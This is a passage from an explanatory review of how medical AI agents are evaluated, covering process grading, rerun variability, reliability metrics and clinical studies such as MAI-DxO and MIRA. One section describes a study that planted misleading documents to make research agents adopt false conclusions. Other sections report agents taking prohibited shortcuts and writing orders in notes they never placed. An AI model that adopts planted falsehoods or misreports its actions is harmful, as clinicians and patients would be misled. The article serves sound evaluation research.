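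These models are more than a year old, so their failure rates may not apply to current ones. But the questions are partly at fault, so a newer model could pass an unchanged benchmark using the same shortcuts. If a model can answer a benchmark's image questions without the images, the benchmark is a poor test of reading images.

A model can reason well and still get the right answer without the scan, because the written history may be enough to make the diagnosis. Evaluators can check this by giving doctors the case without the scan. If the doctors also get it right, the scan was unnecessary. If they can't, the model may have memorised the question or picked up a clue from the answer options. For an agent that writes reports, a better response to a missing scan is to say that it is missing and express less confidence in the conclusion.

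### When the evidence is false

An agent should revise its conclusion when the patient's record changes, but it shouldn't accept every document it finds. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how research agents respond to false sources that look credible. They took 100 general research tasks, not specifically medical, chose one false conclusion for each, and checked those conclusions against authoritative sources. They then produced 5,933 documents supporting the false conclusions and placed some among the material each agent could retrieve.

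The team measured the false-conclusion adoption rate:

adoption rate = reports that endorse the false conclusion ÷ all valid reports

A report that mentioned the false conclusion or argued against it did not count. The main results are averages over two open-source agent systems, each run with three language models. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the agents had access to three misleading documents.

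| Condition | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| No misleading document | 0% |
| One misleading document | 54.7% |
| Three | 61.0% |
| Five | 58.3% |
| Documents from a low-authority institution | 46.2% |
| Documents styled as social media posts | 37.5% |
| Documents introduced before the research began | 40.5% |
| Documents introduced just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

One misleading document was usually enough to make an agent adopt the false conclusion, and adding more made little difference. The document's position in the search results also mattered little, with a rate of adoption of 66.2% near the top and 64.5% near the bottom. When the agent encountered the document mattered much more, perhaps because an agent that sees a false claim early has time to find evidence against it. Google's Gemini Deep Research, the only commercial system in the study, adopted the false conclusion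 in 27% of reports with one misleading document and 54% with three.

The language models could recognise these documents as misleading when asked directly. The team had kept only documents that five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, all classified as misleading. Yet while researching, agents often accepted the same claims without checking them. In one of the two systems, an instruction to verify evidence lowered the rate at which agents adopted the claims from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report gave rates of 20–58%, and using both gave 15–62%, so the combination didn't always help.

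These rates apply only when the agent has encountered a misleading document, and they don't measure how often that happens in practice. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also wrote the documents, ran some of the agents and judged all the reports, so the same errors could affect more than one of these steps. Even so, the rise from 0% to 54.7% is too large to dismiss. Every false report could have cited a source that fully supported it, so a citation check alone would not have caught the problem. A clinical evaluator could run a similar test with a withdrawn guideline or a retracted trial and check whether the agent's recommendation changes.

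### The dispute over grading the path

If an agent's conclusion is right, evaluators disagree about whether they should also grade the steps that led to it.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective in *PLOS Medicine*, that evaluators should consider how an agent reaches a diagnosis as well as whether it is correct. A correct diagnosis of abdominal pain after a series of unnecessary scans, for example, is not as good as the same diagnosis after a careful examination and one blood test. They propose grading whether each action made sense at that point, whether the agent avoided unsafe steps and whether it wasted resources. Because doctors can safely work up the same patient in different ways, they want expert panels to define a range of acceptable practice rather than a single correct sequence.

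Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for agents in general in their position paper, *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*. They want each test question to come with a checklist of recommended steps. The compliance score is the share of those steps that an LLM judge finds in the agent's log. A weighted version penalises risky omissions more heavily.

Their pilot, with 20 non-medical tasks and models from 2025, shows the difficulty as well as the appeal. One task asked for the total points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 had scored in a particular race. GPT-4.1 mini got a compliance score of 97 out of 100 for following the recommended steps, but its answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84 because it added up the points itself instead of running code. That penalty would be reasonable for a chemotherapy dose, but adding a few small numbers without code is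 harmless.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, has 324 sessions in which a model helps a doctor over four turns by searching a patient's record and questioning a simulated patient. AI agents generated a reference list of tool calls for each turn, and trained annotators checked and corrected it, but the score doesn't depend on whether the model follows the list. Du and colleagues reason that a model must have made the correct tool calls if its answer has the correct values from the record. A model therefore gets credit for finding the same facts through tool calls that aren't on the list.

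Grading only the answers still exposed serious weaknesses. On the English version, the models' average rubric score was 82.6% for turns that required one fact but 47.5% for turns that required several sources. Claude Opus 4.7 did best across whole sessions, but it scored at least 60%, a modest threshold, on all four turns in only 23.5% of the English sessions.

Du and colleagues' argument works when an answer contains something the model couldn't have guessed. A model that correctly reports this morning's creatinine as 1.8 almost certainly looked it up or read it in a note. But the value doesn't prove that the model also checked for allergies or reveal an unnecessary test. The argument is weakest for short verdicts, since a model can guess "yes" without opening the record.

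What the agent can do also matters. If it only reads records, an inefficient search wastes time and money. If it can order tests or drugs, a bad step may harm the patient even when the final diagnosis is right, and reviewing the final report cannot undo that harm. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* suggests a middle course for decision support, in which evaluators accept that different lines of reasoning can lead to different reasonable decisions but still require the reasoning that the clinician sees to be safe, suited to the case and consistent with the evidence.

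### Correct verdicts by prohibited shortcuts

*CliniCARE-Bench* provides the most direct evidence in this dispute. Its 750 cases come from 25 types of chart review, each applied to 30 real patient records. In one type, the agent judges whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

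Clinicians wrote two lists for each type of review. One contains required steps, such as finding the patient's usual creatinine. The other contains prohibited shortcuts, such as relying only on a billing code or treating the time a doctor ordered a test as the time it took place. An LLM judge reads the agent's report alongside its log, and gives no credit for a step that the report mentions but the log doesn't confirm. Each step carries one or two points:

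process score = max(0, (points for required steps completed − points for prohibited shortcuts taken) ÷ points for all required steps)

An agent that earns 8 of 10 points for required steps but loses 2 for a prohibited shortcut scores 0.6. The benchmark also reports a stricter measure, defect-free accuracy, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no prohibited shortcut.

In Scale AI's account of its benchmark, *CliniCARE-Bench*, ordinary accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1% across 16 systems, and defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. It fell from near the top to below all but one of the Claude and GPT systems.

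That account also describes a case in which a shortcut led to the wrong answer. A patient with cirrhosis arrived confused, and the question was whether the record established a trigger. The patient had stopped taking a medicine that prevents such episodes, which was a plausible trigger, but nobody had sampled the fluid in the patient's abdomen for infection, the most dangerous possible trigger, so the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm answer, and seven ruled out infection based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid.

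More broadly, when the reference verdict was that the record couldn't settle the question, systems gave a firm answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. They made the opposite mistake, declining to answer a question the record could settle, in 7.3% to 16.5% of cases.

The gap between ordinary and defect-free accuracy doesn't measure harm. A correct verdict doesn't count if the system took any prohibited shortcut, whether clinicians gave that shortcut one point or two, and some shortcuts may have made no difference to the case. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The judge reads very long logs in parts and records a violation if it finds one in any part, which could disadvantage systems that produce longer logs.

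The verdicts treated as correct are themselves uncertain, because three AI systems set most of them by majority vote. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of 70 agreed with 64. They agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts, but with only 18 of the 24 decided two to one. Despite these limits, every system scored lower under the stricter measure and the ranking changed, so *CliniCARE-Bench* gives good reason not to assume that an investigation was sound just because its verdict was correct.

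### Checkpoints and three kinds of grader

A long clinical task leaves evidence at several points, which an evaluator can check without prescribing every step between them. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent works in a test copy of a record system, where it can search a patient's data, prescribe drugs, order tests and write notes. The tasks take an average of 27 tool calls.

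The team divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints of four types. The last column shows how failed checkpoints were distributed, averaged over 12 models.

| Type of checkpoint | What it tests | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Did the agent find the necessary facts? | 12.4% |
| Clinical reasoning | Did it interpret them correctly? | 50.4% |
| Action | Did it place the right orders? | 18.8% |
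| Documentation | Is the written note complete and safe? | 18.4% |

Three kinds of grader mark the checkpoints:

- *Code graders* search the record system for what the agent created, such as a prescription for the right drug at the right dose.
- *Hybrid graders* calculate the correct value from the record, such as a stroke-risk score. A language model then finds the agent's value in its note, and a program compares the two.
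- *LLM-judge graders* use a detailed rubric to mark reasoning and documentation as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

This division makes sense because it saves the language model for questions that a program can't answer. Code graders also catch a fault that a reader of the final report would miss. In the most common failure on action checkpoints, the agent wrote the correct order in the note but never placed it.

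GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks (46.3%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (31.7%). Tasks have almost seven checkpoints on average. If failures were independent, a model that passed about 89% of checkpoints would complete about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46), so averaging over checkpoints would make the same performance look much better.

Clinical reasoning accounted for about half the failures. That figure partly reflects how many reasoning checkpoints the benchmark contains, so it doesn't prove that reasoning was the hardest part. But retrieval accounted for only about an eighth of the failures, which means most happened at checkpoints a retrieval score doesn't cover. *CliniCARE-Bench* cites a related finding by Bedi and colleagues that better component scores did not reliably predict the accuracy of a whole clinical system.

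Checkpoints can also miss errors, since a code grader that checks for the right order may not detect an extra, harmful one. An evaluator can add a checkpoint for each dangerous action that clinicians foresee, and otherwise let the agent choose its route.

One failed run shows how checkpoints and perturbation tests could work together. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the record of a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol. The agent retrieved her diagnoses, drugs and blood results. It then concluded from a high level of renin, a kidney enzyme, that she had the primary form of the disease, and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug she didn't need and that can raise blood pressure. The checkpoints locate the mistake in the reasoning. To test whether the renin result caused it, an evaluator could change only that result, making it normal,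 and see whether the agent still recommends the drug.

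## Repeating the run

If an agent stops recommending fludrocortisone after an evaluator edits the renin result, it might also have changed its advice on a rerun with the unedited record. Perturbation tests therefore need those reruns as a baseline. Reruns also show whether two doctors who ask the same question about the same patient would get the same advice.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

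A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text.

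In practice, repeating a run often doesn't give the same output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and that the batch size can change how the calculation runs. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the text. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed, which makes the random draws repeatable, doesn't prevent this.

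In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated clinical prompts at temperature zero. When their server handled one request at a time, all 20 answers were identical in each of the 12 test settings. With other traffic on the server, the answers varied in four of the 12.

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, with an overhead of about 61.5%. Another team later cut the overhead to about 34%. A hospital that rents a commercial model can't make this change itself.

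An agent's output also varies because live search results change and a slightly different query can lead to different documents. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well research agents find and organise papers, ran each model three times. Scores barely changed when the input was fixed, but varied more when the agents did their own searches.

### Repeatability and robustness

Repeatability is whether the same system gives the same result on the same input. Robustness is whether the result survives a change that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request, a failed tool or a new version of the model.

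Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness as a ratio:

robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, capped at 1

In separate tests, the researchers paraphrased the instructions, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data fields. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the instructions are paraphrased, its robustness to rewording is 0.90 (72/80).

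This ratio compares averages, so it misses changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten cases it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its robustness is still 1. Evaluators should also count the cases whose result changed, as in a perturbation test.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence expires when the model, document collection or tools change, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects. Users may not know that a change has happened, however. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, a study of finance agents, Liu (2026) could get two OpenAI models only under undated names, so the models behind those names might have changed between experiments. Liu therefore repeated the original test alongside a later one, which is a sensible precaution for clinical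 evaluators too.

### Two agents that both average 80%

The myeloma agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points over ten runs. Its answers about individual patients could still have changed from run to run, because an average doesn't show how failures are spread across patients.

Two measures make the difference visible. The first, pass^k, is the chance that an agent passes the same task *k* times in a row, averaged over all tasks. If *p* is the chance of passing a given task and there are *n* tasks:

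pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + pₙ^k) ÷ n

Rabanser and colleagues also define outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = [(2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2pₙ − 1)²] ÷ n

In practice, *p* is the share of runs that passed. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

| | Agent A passes every task 80% of the time | Agent B always passes the same 80% of tasks |
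|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks passed at least once in five runs | Almost 100% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 | 1 |

Agent B is easier to use safely, because its developers can look for what the failed tasks have in common and send those patients to a doctor. Agent A can fail on any patient. But a majority vote over five runs would raise Agent A's success rate to about 94% if its errors are random, and would leave Agent B's at 80%.

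Estimates of pass^k depend on how they are calculated. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare workflows, runs each task three times and counts it toward pass^3 only if all three runs pass. PhysicianBench also uses three runs, but Liu and colleagues cube each task's observed pass rate, so a task that passes twice adds 0.30 instead of 0. Agent A's true pass^3 is 0.51. The first method gives this value on average, while the second gives about 0.63, so results from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

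Using few runs also inflates outcome consistency. With five runs per task, Agent A would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, because it would sometimes pass all five by luck. Evaluators should therefore report the number of runs.

Consistency scores from the paper's preprint can't be compared with the current ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint's formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. The team corrected the formula after readers noticed the mistake.

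### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on the customer service tasks and barely visible on the research questions. Outcome consistency on Princeton's tracker ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

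Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately on average, but on the research questions they were no better at identifying their own wrong answers.

Neither benchmark is medical, and the team used only one agent setup for each. The tests also leave out models released since May 2026. The results are good evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at different rates, but not good evidence of how consistent a current clinical agent is.

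### Same patient, different order

Pass^k and outcome consistency depend only on whether each run passed. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared what the agent ordered. Their method, which they call a same-input rerun, is to run a task again with every input fixed and compare the results.

They used MedAgentBench, a simulated record system in which an agent can record observations, request tests and drugs, and refer patients. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted 50 tasks five times each at two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. The study reports six metrics:

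- *order-set divergence*: whether the runs produced different sets of orders
- *omission split*: whether some runs placed an order and others placed none
- *endpoint divergence*: whether the runs sent their orders to different addresses on the record server
- *clinical-content divergence*: whether a code, recorded value, drug or dose differed
- *trajectory divergence*: whether the steps differed, and where they first did
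- *verdict instability*: whether the benchmark's pass or fail mark changed

The table covers only "ordering groups", the tasks on which at least one of the five runs placed an order, because a task on which no run placed an order can't show a difference in orders.

| | Qwen, temperature 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering groups | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
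| Some runs omitted the order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail mark changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

With Llama at the higher temperature, the orders differed between runs in all 43 groups, but in 22 groups all five runs got the same failing mark on the benchmark. A safety team would want to know about those differences, because omitting a referral and ordering the wrong drug carry different risks.

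Some of the differences came from technical mistakes. Agents sometimes sent an order to the wrong address, and when the team tried this on the real server software, the server rejected it. MedAgentBench doesn't carry out orders, but it reports success for any order it can read, so the agent had no reason to try again. Other differences were clinical. Of the 28 groups whose content differed, 23 had different order codes, 18 had different recorded values, five had different drugs and three had different doses. Some groups differed in more than one of these ways.

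Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim a general rate. They compressed both models to run on one consumer graphics card, and say a leading model might show none of these problems. The substance of the orders changed only on tasks that failed at least one of the five runs, so the study does not show that orders also vary when an agent passes every time.

### Comparing reports written in different words

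Orders have codes and doses that a program can compare, but two reports can give the same advice in different words. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five small models 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a low temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, 76% to 99% of the answers were unique. Yet the similarity in meaning between runs, scored using another language model, was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical.

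Buskila concludes that most of the variation was paraphrase. For example, one model described afibrinogenemia, a rare bleeding disorder, in ten different ways with nearly the same content. But Buskila also warns that this kind of similarity score has a high floor. Elsewhere in the study, MedGemma 1.5 4B and GPT-4.1-nano had almost the same similarity to the reference answers on one set of questions (0.846 and 0.848), although an LLM judge rated their answers 0.45 and 0.73. If such a large gap in quality barely changes the similarity score, a score of 0.95 between two runs can't rule out a dangerous contradiction, such as "60 mg once a day" in one run and "60 mg twice a day" in the other, which differ by only one word.

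It is safer to compare the runs' conclusions and recommended actions, then judge how serious any differences are. Suppose the first report on the 80-year-old woman with the blood clot puts her creatinine clearance at 24 and recommends 60 mg of enoxaparin once a day and another kidney test tomorrow.

| The next run's report | Conclusion about her kidneys | Recommended action | Severity of the difference |
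|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same advice in other words | Same | Same | None |
| Leaves out tomorrow's kidney test | Same | One test missing | Moderate |
| Puts her clearance at 53 and recommends 60 mg twice a day | Different | Double the daily dose | Severe |

A language model can extract the conclusions and actions, but clinicians should rate how severe the differences between runs are, without knowing which run came first. The evaluator can then report the share of run pairs with severe differences.

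Sources can change even more than wording. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial research agent the same non-medical prompt ten times. It measured the overlap between two reports as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was about 0.12 for the organisations and other entities the reports named, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited.

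Short answers can vary much less between runs. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) ran 50 closed questions twice on each of six research agents, and the two runs had the same outcome for 94% to 100% of the questions. The results don't conflict, because the prompts were different. An agent may well reach the same answer through different sources. But if its citations change almost completely between runs, an evaluator who has checked one report's citations knows little about the next one's.

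### Similar steps, different conclusions

An evaluator can also compare the tools an agent used, which is easier than comparing reports. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models attempt 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

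Across repeated runs, the models mostly called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87), but varied more in the details they entered (0.69). The final text was identical less than 5% of the time. When a model's tool sequences for a task were at least 0.90 similar, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% below that level. About 60% of the divergences began in the first two steps, so a developer could catch many of them early.

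The scoring creates part of the link between consistency and success. A run counted as correct only if it used every necessary tool, so skipping a tool on some runs lowered both measures. Vague requests may also have made the agents less consistent and less accurate. The correlation across all combinations of model and task was only 0.32, so inconsistent tool use is a useful warning sign, but measuring consistency is a poor substitute for checking answers.

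Differences in the details that models entered, such as date formats or search terms, didn't predict failure in Yagubyan's tasks. Medical evaluators shouldn't rely on this finding, because a drug dose is also a detail that an agent enters.

Liu's finance study shows how often newer agents reach different conclusions from the same data. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, then decided whether it could forecast returns better than the historical average. Because the data were simulated, Liu knew whether they contained a real predictor. Each agent analysed 40 of the data sets three times. Half of those data sets had no predictor and half had a weak one.

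| Agent | All three runs agreed, no predictor | All three runs agreed, weak predictor | Chance that two runs disagreed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | – | 35% |

The last column shows how often the agent wrongly claimed that it could beat the average, using the first run on each of 110 data sets with no predictor. Each agreement figure is based on only 20 data sets, so small differences between agents mean little.

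A separate experiment added one sentence about earlier research. Opus claimed success in 32% of data sets when the sentence was sceptical and 61% when it was optimistic, while Sol did so in 19% and 59%. A doctor's request that begins "I'm fairly sure this is lupus" might influence a clinical agent in the same way, and rerunning that exact request wouldn't reveal the influence.

### Consistently wrong

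The agent that used a seven-month-old creatinine result could recommend the same double dose on every run, and its outcome consistency for that patient would be a perfect 1. Agreement between runs, like agreement between graders, doesn't show that the shared answer is correct.

In Princeton's tracker, for example, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14. This is partly arithmetic, because an agent that nearly always fails has little room to vary. Outcome consistency can't fall below about 0.44 at an accuracy of 16.7%, but it can fall to 0 at 50%. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy beside consistency and compare consistency mainly between agents of similar accuracy.

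A majority vote across runs can make this problem harder to see. If an agent usually reads the wrong blood result, the vote will discard the occasional run that reads the right one. When runs disagree about a dose or a diagnosis, showing the disagreement to a clinician is safer.

### How many reruns to buy

An evaluator who mainly wants a precise average should use the budget for more tasks rather than more runs of each task. The standard-error formula for cases and graders applies here, with tasks in place of cases and runs in place of graders.

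Suppose an agent passes 80% of the time on average, and half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs of the same task.

| How the evaluator uses 250 runs | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | ±5.0 points |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | ±8.6 points |
| 25 tasks, 10 runs each | ±11.6 points |

The first design gives the narrowest interval but can't measure consistency. The second is a reasonable compromise, as long as the evaluator doesn't treat its 250 results as independent, which would give an interval of ±5.0 points. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for analysing biological data, avoids this mistake by averaging the runs for each task, then calculating the interval from those averages.

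Comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks may take more repetition. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per version, and detecting one point takes 36. These figures assume a typical amount of variation, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a ten-point difference takes far fewer runs.

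*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests sorting tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never solves. An evaluator can then count how many tasks an update moved into or out of the "always" group, since the average could stay the same despite these changes.

Finding rare but dangerous errors takes more runs on fewer cases. If an agent gives the wrong dose in 10% of runs, five runs will miss the error 59% of the time and 30 runs will miss it 4% of the time. Five passes out of five are weak evidence of safety, since the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is 57% to 100%. That interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when there are few runs or all of them pass. A sensible starting point is five runs on each of at least 50 varied tasks, plus 30 runs on each of a handful of cases where a mistake could seriously harm the patient.

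The share of tasks that show any difference between runs will rise as the evaluator adds runs. If an agent places an unusual order in 5% of runs, a task has a 23% chance of showing a difference in five runs and a 40% chance in ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs that differ, which would average 9.5% with either five or ten runs. Pairwise disagreement was 78% for Llama at the higher temperature.

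Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of dissimilar tasks. *Same Patient, Different Order* drew its 50 tasks from only five families. When the team calculated intervals by family instead of by task, the interval for the share of ordering groups whose orders differed ran from 0% to 100% in two of the four settings.

Finally, evaluators need a rule for runs that crash. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and leaves out runs that failed because of the infrastructure, such as a broken test environment. That makes sense for measuring the agent alone, but a doctor waiting for a dose gets no answer whether the agent or the infrastructure failed, so the results should also include the number of crashed runs.

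## Whether graded quality predicts better care

An agent can write a good report on every run and still leave the patient no better off. For the patient to benefit, a clinician has to read the report in time, accept its correct advice and reject the rest. The treatment then has to change, and the patient has to respond to it.

### From a good report to a better outcome

Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an agent would diagnose 900 correctly, with errors unrelated to theirs. The agent would then be right about 180 of the 200 patients the doctors misdiagnose. If the doctors accept half of these corrections, 90 more patients get the right diagnosis. But the agent would also be wrong about 80 of the patients the doctors got right, and if the doctors accept its diagnosis for ten of those, the net gain is 80 patients. The agent's ten-point lead in accuracy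 might then change the treatment of 40 patients and spare five of them a serious complication.

How much doctors will gain from an agent is hard to predict from the agent's own score. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes a table of eight studies that compared AI systems with physicians. Three of them, two by Goh and colleagues and one by McDuff and colleagues, also tested physicians who had the AI's help.

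| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases (Goh, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, five written cases (Goh, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing the right diagnosis, 302 *NEJM* cases (McDuff, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

With the AI's help, doctors closed about a ninth of the gap in the first study, nearly all of it in the second and half in the third. The AI with the largest lead over doctors helped them least. These fractions won't carry over to a current agent, because the tasks differed and the models, GPT-4 and a version of Google's PaLM 2, are long out of date. But an evaluator who tests only the AI won't have the results in the middle column, which show how well doctors do with its help.

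### What each study design measures

| Design | What happens | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The agent works through finished records | Agreement with the known diagnosis, or with what doctors did | Tests that nobody ordered, and the effect on clinicians |
| Simulation | The agent questions a simulated patient and orders tests | How well it gathers information, as well as its conclusion | How real patients behave and what happens to them |
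| Silent running | The agent works on live patients, but nobody treating them sees its output | Accuracy on current patients with messy, incomplete data | Whether clinicians would use the advice |
| Randomised trial in care | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the agent | The effect on decisions and, if the trial is large enough, on patients | Which part of the output made the difference |

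The word "randomised" doesn't guarantee real patients. Goh and colleagues randomised doctors, but the doctors worked on written cases.

Most of the evidence still comes from the first two designs. In a short review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) found mainly technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* describes an earlier review of language models in health care, in which only 5% of studies used real patient data.

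### MAI-DxO: difficult cases, one step at a time

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) produced one of the largest leads over physicians so far. It coordinates a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to order more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Most medical AI instead receives all the findings at once.

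The SDBench test turns 304 published *NEJM* cases into step-by-step diagnostic encounters. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals information when the agent or physician asks for it (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025 preprint). The version of the paper published in *Science* in October 2026 added a set of more typical emergency cases.

International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the *NEJM* cases, while general physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

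MAI-DxO's advantage depends on which physicians it is compared with. In the preprint, its accuracy was four times that of experienced physicians. In the published figures, it is 3.8 times that of physicians without references but 2.3 times that of physicians who could look things up, as doctors normally can. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital would call in a specialist for many of these patients.

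The *NEJM* cases are unusual by design, so a system that always suspects a rare disease has an advantage it wouldn't have in a clinic. SDBench partly guards against over-testing by estimating the cost of every test. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO still scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). But these estimates include only the price of an unnecessary biopsy and leave out physical harms such as bleeding.

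Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will test MAI-DxO's accuracy on real patients, but not whether using it improves their recovery.

### MIRA: from history to admission

MIRA is a later agent from the researcher who led the GPT-4 cancer study. In a test copy of an electronic record system, it can question a patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and arrange admission. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) ran it on 574 past emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Another language model played the patient and answered from the documented history.

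MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases. Accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. On 311 cases that physicians also worked through in the same system, MIRA scored 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of six that included four residents.

The simulated patient answered rephrased questions consistently 99.4% of the time and never gave away the diagnosis in 933 conversations. Real patients are less reliable, because they forget, ramble and contradict themselves.

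The choice of cases is a more serious limit. Every patient had one of eight diagnoses, and the team left out patients who arrived with a different working diagnosis. The 88.9% therefore doesn't measure how often MIRA would wrongly diagnose appendicitis in someone with harmless stomach pain.

Treatment was often graded against what the hospital had done. MIRA requested 53.5% of the recorded procedures, and the board-certified physicians requested 38.3%. These percentages measure how closely their choices matched care in Boston between 2008 and 2019, not whether patients would benefit. The physician groups reflected German emergency staffing, so national habits could explain some of the difference. MIRA's adherence to guidelines, a less local standard, was 35 percentage points higher than the board-certified physicians'.

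The safety results are encouraging, but they cover few patients. A physician checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, allergy mismatches or doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys. When no events occur in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or about 5% here. The record also contained only the first result of each blood test from the first 24 hours, so MIRA could not make the error from the enoxaparin case, where the agent relied on an outdated result.

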